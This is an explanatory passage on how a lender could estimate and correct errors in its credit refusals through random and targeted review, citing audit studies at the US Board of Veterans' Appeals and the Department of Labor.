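To learn the true error rate, the lender needs a random sample. If it reviewed 400 refusals, about 20 would be wrong. Its reviewers would reverse 16 of those and mistakenly reverse 19 correct refusals, for a total of 35 reversals, or 8.8%. The lender could estimate its reviewers' error rates from planted cases and correct for them, which would give 5%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, but that range still rules out 20.6%. Reviewing the sample would take 300 hours and help only 16 wrongly refused applicants.

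To help more people, the lender should review refusals where it expects mistakes. Suppose 2,000 of the refused applicants scored just below the threshold, and 400 of those refusals were wrong. Reviewing all 2,000 would take 1,500 hours and correct 320 mistakes. That is about 4.7 hours per correction, slightly more than the 4.5 hours it takes when applicants ask for review. The lender would also approve 80 applicants it should have refused, and would lose money on some of those loans.

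The result depends heavily on where the mistakes are. A single false record lowered our applicant's score to 560, against a threshold of 600. A check of near misses might have left out this refusal, while a check of refusals caused by one old debt would have included it.

More review doesn't always improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues describe a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which picked 5% to 10% of its draft opinions at random for a quality check. The check had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back to the board. The US Department of Labor has checked samples of denied unemployment claims since 2001, so a large organisation can at least keep sampling refusals for many years.

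Automatic review is also weaker because the affected person takes no part in it. The reviewer would see the unpaid debt in our applicant's file but not the bank statement, because nobody would have asked for it. If a refusal rests on one doubtful record, the lender should write to the applicant about that record before deciding whether the refusal was right.
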